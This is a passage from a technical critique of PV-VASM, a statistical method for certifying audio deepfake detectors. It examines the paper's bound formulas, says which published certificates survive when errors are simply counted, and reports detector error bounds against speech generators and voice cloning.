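The paper's formula leaves out the "− 1". With 20,000 draws and an estimate of 1, the printed formula gives an upper limit of 0.73, which is below the estimate, while the correct formula gives 1.05. The program probably doesn't use the printed formula, because for background noise with 12 batches of 500, that formula would keep p below about 10⁻⁹ on every clip, but the reported average is 0.17.

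Kushnir and colleagues suggest replacing McKay's approximation with another method, such as a bootstrap interval, when c is large. A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. This would not help with the failing detector, because the program's estimate of c is zero and would not trigger the switch. Even if the program did switch, every new sample would consist entirely of perfect scores. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) describes this problem for extreme weather that never occurs in a set of simulations. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) notes that one of the more advanced bootstrap methods is undefined when all samples have the same value, and that bootstrap intervals have no guaranteed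 coverage in general.

A valid upper limit on the mean of e^(tZ) is possible, but using it removes the advantage over counting errors. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) explains that any useful upper limit on a mean requires some assumption about the distribution, and that a known range is enough. The range of e^(tZ) is known because the scores lie between 0 and 1. But after 20,000 perfect scores, a valid limit must still allow for a failure rate of 0.069%. Even with the best choice of t, the bound on the error rate is then 5.3%, about 76 times the limit from counting errors.

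### Certificates that hold without the approximation

This criticism does not invalidate most of the published certificates. Whenever the detector makes an error, the term e^(t(Z − 1/2)) is at least 1. One error in a batch of 1,000 therefore makes the batch's average at least 0.001, and dividing by 0.9 gives a bound of at least 0.0011. The detector must therefore have made no errors on any clip certified at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³ in the table.

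For clips with 20,000 draws and no errors, counting alone puts the error rate below 0.07% at the stated confidence, so the whole 10⁻³ column is valid for them whatever the value of c. That column covers 98.3% of clips for low-pass filtering, 61.3% for pitch shift and 8.3% for room echo, almost the same shares as at 10⁻⁵. For background noise, 6,000 draws without an error only put the error rate below 0.23%.

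The certificates at 5% also hold. If the true error rate were above 5%, the expected number of errors in each batch would be above 50, but the program could issue a certificate only if all 20 batches had fewer than 45. The probability of this is less than one in ten trillion. For background noise, which has only six batches, it is about one in 10,000.

### Certifying a detector against a speech generator

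PV-VASM can also test a detector against a speech generator. The tester repeatedly draws a text and settings such as voice and speaking rate, and has the generator produce a new recording each time instead of altering one recording. An error here means that the detector calls a synthetic recording genuine. The test gives a single upper bound on the detector's error rate for that generator, under the chosen distribution of texts and settings.

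Kushnir and colleagues took most of their texts from Mozilla Common Voice, a public speech collection. They tested four open-source generators and two commercial ones, ElevenLabs and Finevoice. They used 10% of each generator's recordings to fine-tune the detector and kept the other 90% for verification.

| Generator | Recordings drawn for the bound | Bound before fine-tuning | Bound after fine-tuning |
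|---|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 130,000 | 0.135 | 0.069 |
| Finevoice | 5,000 | 0.145 | 0.072 |
| ElevenLabs | 3,000 | 0.331 | 0.200 |
| F5-TTS | 200,000 | 0.402 | 0.232 |
| Silero | 13,000 | 0.503 | 0.058 |
| CosyVoice | 20,000 | 0.524 | 0.266 |

The bounds are much higher than those for most altered recordings. Fine-tuning reduced most of them by a factor of 1.7 to 2, and Silero's by a factor of almost 9. Some of the difference between generators comes from δ, which was 0.9 for CosyVoice and 0.5 for Silero. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the largest batch average, so Silero's bound of 0.503 corresponds to an average of 0.25.

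Five of the six bounds after fine-tuning do not qualify as certificates at α = 10⁻⁶ under PV-VASM's own rule, because p is above α/2. For ElevenLabs, p is 0.0039. Counting errors supports these bounds too. A bound is always at least the highest share of errors in any batch, divided by δ. If the true error rate were above one of the published bounds, the probability of results this good would be far below one in a million.

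The true rates may be much lower. If a share q of the recordings fool the detector completely and the rest get a perfect score, the inequality gives a bound of about 2√q before the division by δ. Vosk's initial bound of 0.135 could therefore come from an error rate of about 0.3%. Counting errors in the same 130,000 recordings would give an upper limit less than half a percentage point above the observed rate, with the same confidence.

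Kushnir and colleagues describe PV-VASM as suitable for unseen synthesis methods, meaning generators the detector was not trained on. The tester still needs thousands of recordings from the generator, because the bound comes from the detector's scores on them. A tester therefore cannot certify a detector against a generator that a forger keeps private. A bound for Vosk does not apply to CosyVoice, and a new version of Vosk, or a different choice of voices and texts, would require a new test.

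For voice cloning, the tester chooses a recording of the person to be imitated, and the generator speaks new texts in that voice. Kushnir and colleagues used 5,000 draws for each bound and relaxed α to one in 10,000. Before fine-tuning, 92% of the cases with XTTS-v2 had a certified error rate below 5%, but none of those with F5-TTS did. After fine-tuning, the share rose to 96% for XTTS-v2 and stayed at zero for F5-TTS. The detector's original training data included some XTTS-v2 speech, which partly explains the better result for that generator.

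A forger who can query the detector can keep trying different recordings. If one recording in 20 evades detection, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 99.4%.
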